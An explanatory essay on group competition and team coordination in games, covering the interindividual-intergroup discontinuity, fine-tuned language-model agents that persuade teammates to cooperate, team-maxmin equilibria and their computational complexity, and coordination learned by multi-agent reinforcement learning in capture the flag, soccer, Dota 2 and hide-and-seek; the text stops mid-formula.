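Psychologists have many times compared groups that deal with groups to individuals who deal with individuals. The groups are generally more competitive, which is called the *interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect*. In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1994), Insko, Schopler, Bornstein and colleagues found the effect in both the intergroup prisoner's dilemma and the intergroup public goods game. It was as large with three parties as with two.

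Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 such comparisons and found that the gap was larger when the group made a joint decision instead of its members deciding separately, when communication was free, and when the conflict of interest was severe. The gap was smaller against opponents whom the experimenter had made reciprocate than against opponents who chose freely or whom the experimenter had made cooperate.

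The main explanation is that groups feel more greed and more fear than individuals do. In a prisoner's dilemma, greed corresponds to the gain from defecting against a cooperator (*T* − *R*), and fear to the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector (*P* − *S*). Both are 3 points in an ordinary round of the Red-Black Game and 30 in the last. Insko and colleagues found that discussions between groups contained more statements of greed and more statements of fear than discussions between individuals. The effect of the opponent's behavior suggests greed in particular, since a group has nothing to fear from an opponent that always cooperates. Even a greedy group has a reason to cooperate with an opponent that reciprocates.

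Fear may depend on whether a player faces an individual or a group. *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions* (McGlynn and Harding, 2009), an experiment with 487 students, found more cooperation when individuals played other individuals than when they played groups. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* tests voting more directly. Two sets of three people played a prisoner's dilemma in which a majority vote bound both sides, only one's own side, only the other side, or neither. The article attributes the discontinuity jointly to acting as a group and to interacting with one.

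Another proposed cause is diffused responsibility, where a member can vote for a selfish choice and let the group take the blame. If that were the main cause, making members answer for their choices should shrink the effect. But *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports that groups were even more competitive relative to individuals when people were accountable, which suggests that members feel pressure to favor their own side.

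Another possible explanation is that groups understand the game better than individuals do. One member may notice that defection always pays more and convince the rest. This could account for some of the greedy talk, and it is hard to rule out when a game has only one round. Voting itself explains less. A majority vote exaggerates whatever most members already favor, so if most people would cooperate on their own, voting should make a group more cooperative than its members unless something changes their minds first.

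Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues point out that players in most of these experiments can see exactly what the other side did, while people outside the laboratory misread each other and make mistakes. Groups also do not always stay competitive. Teams in Goren and Bornstein's contests reached truces, and they had 60 rounds in which to reward restraint and punish attacks.

### One trained member in a team of five

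If one persuasive member can turn a group toward competition, one might also turn it toward cooperation. Hsing and colleagues trained a language-model agent, which they called a *seed*, to persuade its team to cooperate. Before each vote, the agents on a team take turns making arguments, which all their teammates receive. The software then clears the discussion and keeps only the results, so an agent must argue for a policy again every round to keep its team on it.

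To make the training examples, a large model called Kimi-K2 wrote speeches for 10,000 games against scripted opponents. Each speech had to answer earlier speakers, appeal to the welfare of both teams and end with a vote to cooperate. The researchers then *fine-tuned* a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by training it further on these examples. They tested it in an abstract version of the game and in two stories absent from the training, one about tariffs and one about sharing computer chips. In the main experiments, the opponent was a script that played Red in every round.

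Teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Teams with one seed among the five cooperated in 62.2%, and teams of five seeds in 95.6%. *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier account of the same project by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reported nearly identical numbers. The content of the training evidently mattered, because a control model fine-tuned on general reasoning problems had much less effect. Teams with one control model cooperated in 41% of rounds, and teams of five in 31%. However, a good prompt could be as effective as the seed's training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the seed when its prompt told it to value everyone's welfare equally, and fell behind only without that instruction.

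The same seed also raised cooperation among other companies' models. Across the three versions of the game, one seed raised average cooperation from 65% to 92% in teams of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 41% to 66% in teams of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The effect varied a good deal between stories. In a separate set of five runs with Qwen agents, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip-sharing story but only from 32% to 36% in the tariff story.

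### Persuasion or an extra vote

A seed also votes, which could by itself explain part of the increase in cooperation. Suppose unmodified agents vote independently and each votes Black with the same probability. A team of five then cooperates 24.8% of the time if that probability is about 36%. If a seed that always votes Black replaces one of the five, the team needs only two Black votes from the other four, and its cooperation rate rises to about 45% even if those four vote as before. On these assumptions, the seed's vote accounts for about 20 of the 37 points that the seed added. It would account for less if the agents tend to vote alike, which is likely because they run the same model and take part in the same discussion.

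Hsing and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of persuasion by letting the seeds vote but allowing them to say only that they were voting Black. They report that cooperation collapsed.

| Seeds in the team | Cooperation, seeds muted | Both teams' points, seeds muted | Cooperation, seeds can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38% | −31 | 62% |
| Two | 44% | −13 | 82% |
| Three | 50% | 0 | 89% |
| Four | 50% | 0 | 98% |

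The last two rows can't be read literally, because three seeds are already a majority of five. If they vote Black as they announce, the team should cooperate every time. The muted figures most likely average both teams. If one team always plays Black and the other always plays Red, the average is exactly 50% and the combined score is zero.

The first two rows also fit the reading that the percentages are averages across both teams. The combined score depends only on how often the two teams cooperate in total, and averages of 38% and 44% would give about −36 and −18, close to the reported −31 and −13. If 38% were instead the seeded team's own rate against an opponent that always plays Red, the combined score would be about −93. On the averages reading, with an opponent that always plays Red, the muted seeds' teams cooperated at twice the listed rates, or 76%, 88%, 100% and 100%, all higher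 than the rates for seeds that could argue. If these rates are right, the test doesn't support the claim that arguments drive the effect, and a bare "I vote Black" may have been enough.

There is better evidence that seeds influence their teammates in some way. With one seed on the team, unmodified agents switched to Black after the discussion 61 times and to Red 28 times. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%. By the same arithmetic as before, one fixed vote for Red would have lowered it only to about 42%. In teams of ten, two seeds raised cooperation from about 40% to nearly 100%, though their votes alone should have raised it only to about two-thirds. In a public goods game with no vote, unmodified agents contributed about a quarter more with four seeds present than with none.

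The seeds' influence partly persisted when Hsing and colleagues replaced every seed with an unmodified agent after teams had settled into cooperation. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had had one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had had three. It held up almost completely in the stories about a pandemic and AI safety, but fell more in the abstract game and a story about an election. The remaining agents may have adopted the seeds' reasoning, or they may have seen that earlier choices were mostly Black and continued the pattern. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the agents could still see the results of earlier rounds.

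### From voting to trading

Hsing and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to a different kind of game by putting the agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world with no teams or votes. A hundred agents move around a grid, gathering sugar and spice. They need both to stay alive but use them up at different rates, so most do better by trading. They bargain in pairs, and either agent can break a deal after agreeing to it.

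In one comparison, all the agents were prompted to get as rich as possible and treat trust as a liability. Agents with the seed's training completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents. 85% of the trained agents lived to old age, compared with 13% of the unmodified ones. This is impressive transfer from a game about voting, since the training outweighed a prompt that pushed the other way. But every agent in the successful population had the training, so the comparison does not show cooperation spreading from one agent to another.

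A second experiment did look for spread, by mixing trained agents into a neutral population. Neutral agents traded well with the trained ones, completing 76% to 83% of those encounters. Trade among the neutral agents themselves hardly changed:

| Share of trained agents | Trades completed between neutral agents | The same, late in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
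| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Neutral agents clearly became better partners to each other only when half the population had the training, and then only late in the simulation. Hsing and colleagues attribute the difference from the Red-Black Game to the way agents communicate. A speech to the team reaches every voter at once, while a trader meets one partner at a time, and many neutral agents have had several bad encounters before they meet a trained one. The trained agents in this experiment were also prompted to help others and to accept bad deals from anyone close to starving, so the fine-tuning may not fully explain the improvement.

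### Cooperating with a team that always defects

A team cannot get an opponent that always plays Red to cooperate. When the seeds doubled cooperation in the main experiments, they persuaded their teammates to keep giving points to a team that gave none back. The following scores are calculated from the payoffs, assuming that a team plays Black equally often in ordinary and multiplied rounds.

| How often the team plays Black | Its score | Opponent's score | Both |
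|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −75 | −75 | −150 |
| 24.8% (no seed) | −94 | −19 | −113 |
| 62.2% (one seed) | −122 | 65 | −57 |
| 95.6% (five seeds) | −147 | 140 | −7 |
| Always | −150 | 150 | 0 |

Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. In the prompts for the tariff and chip-sharing stories, the goal was to maximize the total for both teams. That goal creates no dilemma, because choosing Black adds 6 to the total whatever the opponent does. A seed that argues for Black is therefore correcting its teammates' mistake. In the prompt for the abstract game, the goal was only "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", which could mean the team's total or everyone's. Simpson noticed the same ambiguity in the training exercise for people, where "you" must avoid a negative score and most groups assume "you" means their own group.

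The seed is a liability for a team that wants a good score because of how Hsing and colleagues trained it. They told Kimi-K2 to keep cooperating even after being exploited, and they discarded examples whose reasoning involved retaliation. One of the scripted opponents in the training games cooperated except in rounds 5, 8 and 10. Against that script, a team that always followed the seed's advice would lose, scoring −87 points to the opponent's 129. Human groups would probably exploit such a team too, since Wildschut and colleagues found that the gap between groups and individuals was larger against opponents who always cooperate than against those who reciprocate.

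A team can cooperate at much less risk by playing Black first and then copying the other team's previous move (tit-for-tat). Against constant Red it would finish on −78, only 3 points worse than never cooperating, and against a willing partner it would still earn the full 75. The other team could still betray it in round 10, when there is no later round in which to respond. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* expresses doubt that instructions to sacrifice one's own payoff would keep working under stronger pressure to optimize, and proposes changing the rules so that cooperation becomes the rational choice. In the Red-Black Game, removing the tenfold multiplier from the last round would cut the gain from a final betrayal from 30 points to 3.

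## Coordinating with teammates without talking

Teams in the Red-Black Game could talk before every vote. If teammates share one payoff but cannot talk once a contest begins, they have no reason to free ride, but they can still win less than a single player in their place would. They have to coordinate their actions, by matching them or dividing the work, while staying unpredictable to the other side. For example, two guards with three gates to watch waste a guard if both pick the same gate, but if they always watch the same two, a thief will use the third.

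### Two teammates and a guesser

Two teammates each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and at the same moment an opponent guesses left or right. The team wins 1 point if the teammates match and the opponent guesses the other side, and nothing otherwise. The opponent loses whatever the team wins, so the game is zero-sum. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through an equivalent game with pennies.

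If both teammates always go left, they always match, but an opponent who knows their habit guesses left and they never win. They therefore have to randomize. Let the first go left with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, each tossing her own coin. The team's chance of winning is

*pq* if the opponent guesses right, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent guesses left.

An opponent who knows *p* and *q* will make whichever guess leaves the team the smaller chance, so the team can guarantee only the smaller of the two chances. Their product is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Neither *p*(1 − *p*) nor *q*(1 − *q*) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two chances cannot both exceed 1/4. The best guarantee is therefore 1/4, which the team gets when both members toss fair coins.

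If the teammates share a coin flip that the opponent cannot see, they can both go left on heads and right on tails. They then always match, and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2. No plan can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time whenever the teammates match.

| The team's plan | Chance of matching | Guaranteed chance of winning |
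|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 100% | 0% |
| One always goes left, the other tosses a coin | 50% | 0% |
| Each goes left 70% of the time, independently | 58% | 9% |
| Each tosses her own fair coin | 50% | 25% |
| Both follow one secret coin | 100% | 50% |

Teammates who randomize separately become harder to predict but often fail to match each other's choices. A shared coin lets them match while staying unpredictable to the opponent.

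### Why the order of commitment matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, the order in which the players announce their strategies doesn't matter, provided they announce only the probability of each move and not the move itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee herself by announcing first equals the lowest her opponent can hold her to by announcing first.

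Suppose the opponent in the left-right game commits first, to guessing left with probability *z*. The teammates, knowing *z*, can both go right and win with probability *z*, or both go left and win with probability 1 − *z*. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so the opponent cannot hold the team below 1/2. Guessing at random holds it to exactly 1/2. For independent teammates the two sides of von Neumann's equation therefore differ:

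max over *p*, *q* of min over *z* = 1/4, but min over *z* of max over *p*, *q* = 1/2.

When the team moves second, it doesn't need to be unpredictable, so its members can agree on a side. When it moves first, it needs an even mixture of "both left" and "both right", but if teammates flip separate coins, they will sometimes choose different sides. The minimax theorem assumes that players can mix any two of their strategies. A shared coin lets the team do this, so it does equally well whether it moves first or second.

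A Nash equilibrium does not solve the problem either, because it only rules out gains from one player's change. If all three players toss fair coins, the team wins a quarter of the time. It would win half the time if both teammates switched to always going left, but neither gains by switching alone. In a worse equilibrium, both teammates always go left and the opponent always guesses left. The team never wins, and a teammate who switches to the right alone still loses because the two no longer match. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls an equilibrium *local* if no single member can improve on it and *global* if the whole team cannot improve on it together, a distinction that matters for programs that learn over many games.

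### Team-maxmin equilibrium and agreement before play

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team with a common payoff facing a single adversary. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the members choose separate mixed strategies *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ that together maximize the team's worst-case payoff,

min over *y* of *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*),

where *y* is the adversary's strategy and *U* the team's expected payoff. In the left-right game this means two fair coins and a value of 1/4. Members may settle on their probabilities together in advance, but each must make her own random draw.

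In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) write that von Stengel and Koller's main result was that the adversary always has a response that forms a Nash equilibrium with a team-maxmin strategy. No other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. A team-maxmin equilibrium therefore gives the team a definite target, which Nash equilibrium alone may not, since the left-right game has one Nash equilibrium worth 1/4 to the team and others worth nothing. In *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, Iimura (2024) extended the proof that team-maxmin equilibria exist to a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

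Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, added versions for teams that can communicate. If the members can talk only before play, they can choose a probability distribution over joint plans, draw one plan in secret and follow it. Farina compares this to sealing each plan in an envelope and picking one just before the game. Members who cannot meet then can use a public signal such as a clock, provided they have agreed on a secret rule for turning the time into an envelope number. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, note that drawing a joint plan this way is the best a team can do without communicating during play.

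Bridge partners and colluding poker players can agree on a plan before the game but cannot talk during play. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a plan can also let teammates pass information silently. For instance, they can agree that a certain public play will signal a certain card in hand. Teammates need no extra incentive to keep to the plan because they share the team's winnings. Goren and Bornstein's players earned more by breaking a promise to contribute, so they could not be sure their teammates would keep one.

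Communication during play can help even more. Suppose the left-right game has a third teammate who makes no choice herself but sees the opponent's guess before the other two choose. Celli and Gatti call this player a spy. If she can tell her teammates what she sees, the team wins every time. Otherwise, its chance of winning is still 1/2 with a shared coin and 1/4 without one.

The loss from acting independently grows quickly with team size. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game in which every player has *m* options and the team wins only if all its members choose the same option as the opponent. With *t* teammates, a shared signal guarantees a 1/*m* chance of winning, but independent choices guarantee only 1/*m*ᵗ. Four teammates with three options each would win a third of the time with a signal and once in 81 games without one. The ratio between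 the two guarantees, *m*ᵗ⁻¹, is the largest possible in any game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Typical losses may be much smaller. When Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, the ratio for two teammates settled at about 1.15 as the number of options grew, so a shared signal raised the team's guaranteed payoff by about 15% at most. But random payoffs do not particularly reward matching. In one structured game they tested, a model of firms competing on price, a shared signal seemed to matter more as the number of options grew. The random-game average is therefore a poor guide to contests where the team must concentrate its forces or cover different targets.

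### Teams on both sides

Schulman and Vazirani asked how much the order of commitment can matter when both sides are teams of independent players. They had in mind firms and also evolution, where the genes of a species can be seen as teammates that share its fate but vary independently.

In one example, two teams of equal size play, and each player chooses 0 or 1. A team that is not unanimous loses to one that is, and two divided teams tie. If both are unanimous, team A wins when the teams chose the same number and team B wins when they chose different ones. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

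Suppose each team has two members and Team A must commit first. Team A's best independent strategy is for both members to toss fair coins. Team B can then choose 0 unanimously and lose only if both of A's members also choose 0. That happens a quarter of the time, so B's expected payoff is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. By the same argument, B expects −1/2 if it must commit first. The difference of 1 is the game's *duality gap*, the advantage of committing last. If each team had its own secret shared coin, the order would not matter and both teams would expect 0.

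Schulman and Vazirani proved that, with *k* players per team, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is

2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ).

| Players per team | Largest gap, out of a possible 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.875 |

For large teams, committing last can turn almost certain defeat into almost certain victory. When everyone moves at once, neither team commits last, and there is no single amount that the teams should expect to win. A team that does badly in such a contest may have played as well as independent players could.

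They also found that if team members choose each action as often as they would under a good shared plan, but independently of one another, the team is not guaranteed any particular share of the plan's value. They and Basilico and colleagues each had to construct different strategies to limit the loss.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

The left-right game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, a team needs a method whose running time stays manageable as the game grows. In practice, this usually means *polynomial time*, which is at most a fixed power of the game's size. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time.

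Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium. To study how long it takes to find one, computer scientists group such search problems into classes. The class PPAD includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. CLS, short for *continuous local search*, is a class within PPAD. A program can solve any problem in CLS by repeated small improvements, though it may need an enormous number of them. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

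| Players on each side | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Error shrinking only polynomially with the size of the game |

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) established how hard it is to compute an approximate equilibrium between a team and one adversary. Its method adjusts the team's strategy step by step to improve the team's worst-case result. Once small adjustments stop helping, linear programming finds a strategy for the adversary that completes the approximate equilibrium. The proof that this problem is CLS-complete originally needed teams with many members, but *The Complexity of Symmetric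 Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) showed that two teammates are enough.

The case of two full teams took longer to settle. In *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2025) studied games built from interactions between pairs of players, and left open whether two teams were enough to make such games as hard as general ones. In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that two teams are enough, even with two players on each. Finding an equilibrium is therefore no easier when there are only two opposed objectives than when every player wants something different.

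Against one adversary, the time needed to find an approximate answer grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required, as Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note. The 2026 proof rules out such a method for two full teams unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. It also helps explain why some natural learning methods had failed to converge even in two-against-two games. Whether a fixed, coarse precision makes the problem easier is still open.

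These results concern finding any equilibrium, including ones in which the team never wins. Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is harder, even with a fixed number of players. But a hardness proof concerns the worst cases, so a particular game may still be solvable. Basilico and colleagues solved most of their random games exactly when there were two teammates with up to 15 actions each.

More communication between teammates tends to raise their payoff and make their best strategy easier to compute. A team that can talk privately throughout a game acts as one player, and Celli and Gatti give a polynomial-time method for finding its best strategy. Teammates who can talk only before play are an intermediate case. Their problem is a linear program in a one-move game, although the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the size of the team. In games with several moves it can be intractable,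 because the team acts like a single player who forgets some of what she has seen. Games in which a supposed teammate may be a hidden opponent are considerably harder still.

### Copies of one language model

Copies of the same language model may have something like a shared plan without agreeing on one. If they reason the same way, each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. They may also settle on a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for each to choose it independently.

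Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen models in games with one round, no communication and no shared memory. The prompts told each agent that its counterparts were running the same model. In the two-player games, each agent saw the payoff table, was to maximize its own reward, and gave a probability for each available action. The researchers calculated the expected joint payoff from these probabilities and converted it to a score:

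*s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* ≥ *N*, and *s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* < *N*.

Here *a* is the joint payoff the agents achieved, *N* is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and *O* and *W* are the best and worst joint payoffs in the table. A score of 1 means the best possible outcome, 0 means the agents did as well as in that equilibrium, and −1 means the worst possible outcome.

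In the game known as battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Suppose they get 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Each expects 1.2 points in the mixed equilibrium, so *N* is 2.4, while *O* is 5 and *W* is 0. Two agents score 1 if both choose A and −1 if each chooses its own favorite.

The study's two frontier models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and battle of the sexes. The other eleven models were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied widely. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the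 stag hunt and the public goods game. Larger open models did not consistently beat smaller ones. Performance hardly changed as the number of actions rose from two to ten.

Beating the baseline means different things in different games. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so beating the baseline shows that the agents found the better of two stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it shows that both agents cooperated even though each could have gained by defecting.

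### Where agents must differ

Several open models did very badly when the two players had to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Some models also failed in battle of the sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that reasoning alike helps copies of a model choose the same action but gives them no way to take different roles.

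This explanation is convincing for the failures but makes the successes puzzling. If two copies have exactly the same information, each chooses the first of two options with the same probability *p*, and they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is at most 1/2, which the mixed equilibrium already gives when both ways of differing have the same payoffs. Yet GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies must have had different information. The researchers ran them as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts revealed those roles, a model could have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" in place of a plan agreed before play, and the models that failed may not have used the roles this way.

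### From pairs to teams

Eleven open models also played games between two teams of two or three members each. The payoffs depended only on how many members of each team chose each action. The table gives the best score any model achieved in each type of game.

| Type of game | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: each team must reach its own target | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Congestion: crowding a resource hurts both teams | 0.51 | Below 0 |
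| Zero-sum: one team gains when the other loses | 0.49 | Below 0 |
| Public goods: everyone benefits from costly effort | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Coordination: the teams gain by choosing similarly | 0.13 | Below 0 |
| Best shot: the highest effort can help both teams | 0.00 | Below 0 |

With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B led in nearly every type of game. With three actions, the other models fell below the baseline in nearly every type of game, mostly to between −0.07 and −0.26. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the larger number of possible combinations caused this drop. A team of three can split between two actions in 4 ways and between three actions in 10, so each agent must consider more possibilities when predicting its teammates. This explanation fits the steady results for pairs, where an agent has only one partner to predict.

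However, the evidence for a general collapse is limited. The team experiments leave out the two frontier models, which did best in pairs, because testing them would have cost too much. These models were also much better than most of the open models when agents had to take different roles, as teams often require. Each team game had only 8 or 9 trials. In the public goods and best-shot games, effort is deducted from an agent's payoff, so a low score may reflect reluctance to make the effort rather than a failure to coordinate.

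The score is also poorly suited to contests because it adds up both teams' payoffs. A team that beats its rival raises the score only if the two teams' combined payoff increases. If every outcome of a game has the same total, *O*, *N* and *W* are equal and the formula would divide by zero. Sinishaw and colleagues therefore excluded such games, and their zero-sum category contains only hybrids in which the total can change. The team results show how well all the agents did together, but not whether either team could coordinate against an opponent.

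Success in the matching games would not settle that question either. Two copies that always choose "left" match perfectly, but an opponent who runs the same model can predict them just as easily as they predict each other, so the habit guarantees them no wins in the left-right game. A better test would have copies of a model play that game against an opponent who knows how often they choose each side. If they won more than a quarter of the time against the opponent's best guess, they would be coordinating in a way the opponent could not predict.

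## How training against another team produces coordination

Programs trained by reinforcement learning can play millions of matches alongside their teammates, unlike copies of a language model that meet for a single round and cannot practice together. Some of these programs learn to divide up work without exchanging messages. Much of what they learn depends on the other team, because that team is learning too.

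### Self-play and populations

*Self-play* means training a program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a team game, the training runs in a loop:

1. The current policy controls the players on both teams for a match.
2. Each player receives a reward, which may be its own or the same for the whole team.
3. The training software adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.
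4. The improved policy takes over both teams, so the opponents improve as well.
5. Tactics that worked against the old opponents start to fail, which favors any new tactic that beats them.

A beginner that plays an expert loses whatever it does, so it learns little from the results about which of its actions were better. A copy of the learner is always about as good as the learner, and the tasks get harder as the players improve, without anyone designing a series of lessons.

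A program that trains only against its latest version may go around in circles, forgetting each answer as it learns another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that has learned to beat rock with paper must next learn to beat paper. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, therefore played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each older version a score that fell whenever the current version beat it. The software picked versions with higher scores more often, so those that had become easy to beat gradually dropped out.

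In *population-based training*, researchers train a few dozen programs at once and draw both teammates and opponents from the group. From time to time the software compares two programs. If one is clearly weaker, the software replaces its policy and settings with copies of the other's, making small random changes to the settings. Each program therefore has to play with many partners as well as against many opponents.

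### Capture the flag and simulated soccer

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 programs to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). In each five-minute match, two teams of two tried to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to their own. The programs received only the pixels on their screens and the game's points, and every match used a new map.

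In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, a pair of trained programs captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Fast reactions explain part of that margin. The programs responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the programs' accuracy to the human level, the programs still won more often than people did.

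Winning does not measure how much teammates coordinate, so Jaderberg and colleagues also sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types of behavior. Midway through training, the programs often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag. They later mostly stopped doing this, and toward the end they defended their home base more often. One unit in the network was active only when the teammate held the flag, so the program was evidently keeping track of its partner, though this alone does not show that it used the information well.

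In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 32 programs to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator, drawing the four players for each match at random. Early in training, teammates crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 meters became as common as interceptions over the same distance.

Liu and colleagues tested passing directly by giving one player the ball, putting two opponents in front of it, and placing a teammate to the left or right. After 5 billion steps of training, the player completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56. Interceptions fell from 100 to 24 on the first side and from 90 to 27 on the second.

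In another test, researchers gave a program a false position for one player at a time and measured how much its choice of action changed. Its choice changed more when the false position was for its teammate than when it was for either opponent. This is better evidence of coordination than a win rate, because a player that ignored its teammate could still win by being fast or accurate.

### Dota 2

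In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy a structure in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per player. OpenAI trained its system over ten months, and in April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The contest was narrower than the normal game because the system supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and hand-written rules handled some choices, such as buying items.

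A separate copy of the same network controlled each of the five heroes, and all the copies received nearly identical information. An extra input identified the hero each copy controlled, so the copies could take different roles. Some of Sinishaw and colleagues' language models failed to take different roles.

Berner and colleagues mainly measured skill, but one of their analyses is relevant to coordination. They trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's internal state, whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes sometimes rose together before a joint attack. In a few cases the predictions for one or two heroes stayed low, and in the replay those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. This suggests that the copies had different plans when necessary, although the evidence comes from a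 single game.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a rival team acting as a curriculum. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

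| Stage | New tactic | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
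| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Players earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. Seekers learned to chase, which made it worthwhile for hiders to build shelters, and the shelters in turn made it worthwhile for seekers to use ramps.

The role of teamwork is less clear. Baker and colleagues report that teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider, which they interpret as division of labor. But on average, each hider in a team of three locked fewer than half as many boxes as a lone hider. That may only be because boxes or time ran out, so these figures are weak evidence either way. Hiders often brought separate boxes to the building site, which is stronger evidence of division of labor.

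All six stages also appeared when one hider played one seeker, so the arms race did not require teammates. In arenas without walls, however, players trained in teams of one to three reached four stages, while those trained one against one reached only two. Teammates may have made harder tactics possible there, or the variety of team sizes may have helped the players learn.

### Mixing individual and team rewards

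The four systems tie a player to its team in different ways.

| Game | What training maximizes for each player | What links this to the team's success |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Its own points, weighted by type of event | Programs whose teams lose copy programs whose teams win |
| Soccer | Rewards for goals, for approaching the ball and for moving it toward the goal | The same replacement of weaker programs |
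| Dota 2 | A mixture of its own points and the team's average | The weight on the average rises during training |
| Hide-and-seek | One reward for the whole team | Teammates always receive the same amount |

In capture the flag and soccer, the software also adjusted the weights on different rewards as programs replaced one another. A program tended to disappear if the weight on its own points made it lose matches. Selection therefore produces some of the loyalty in these populations, even though each player learns from its own rewards.

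OpenAI Five used an explicit formula. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the average for its team is ρ̄, training uses the reward

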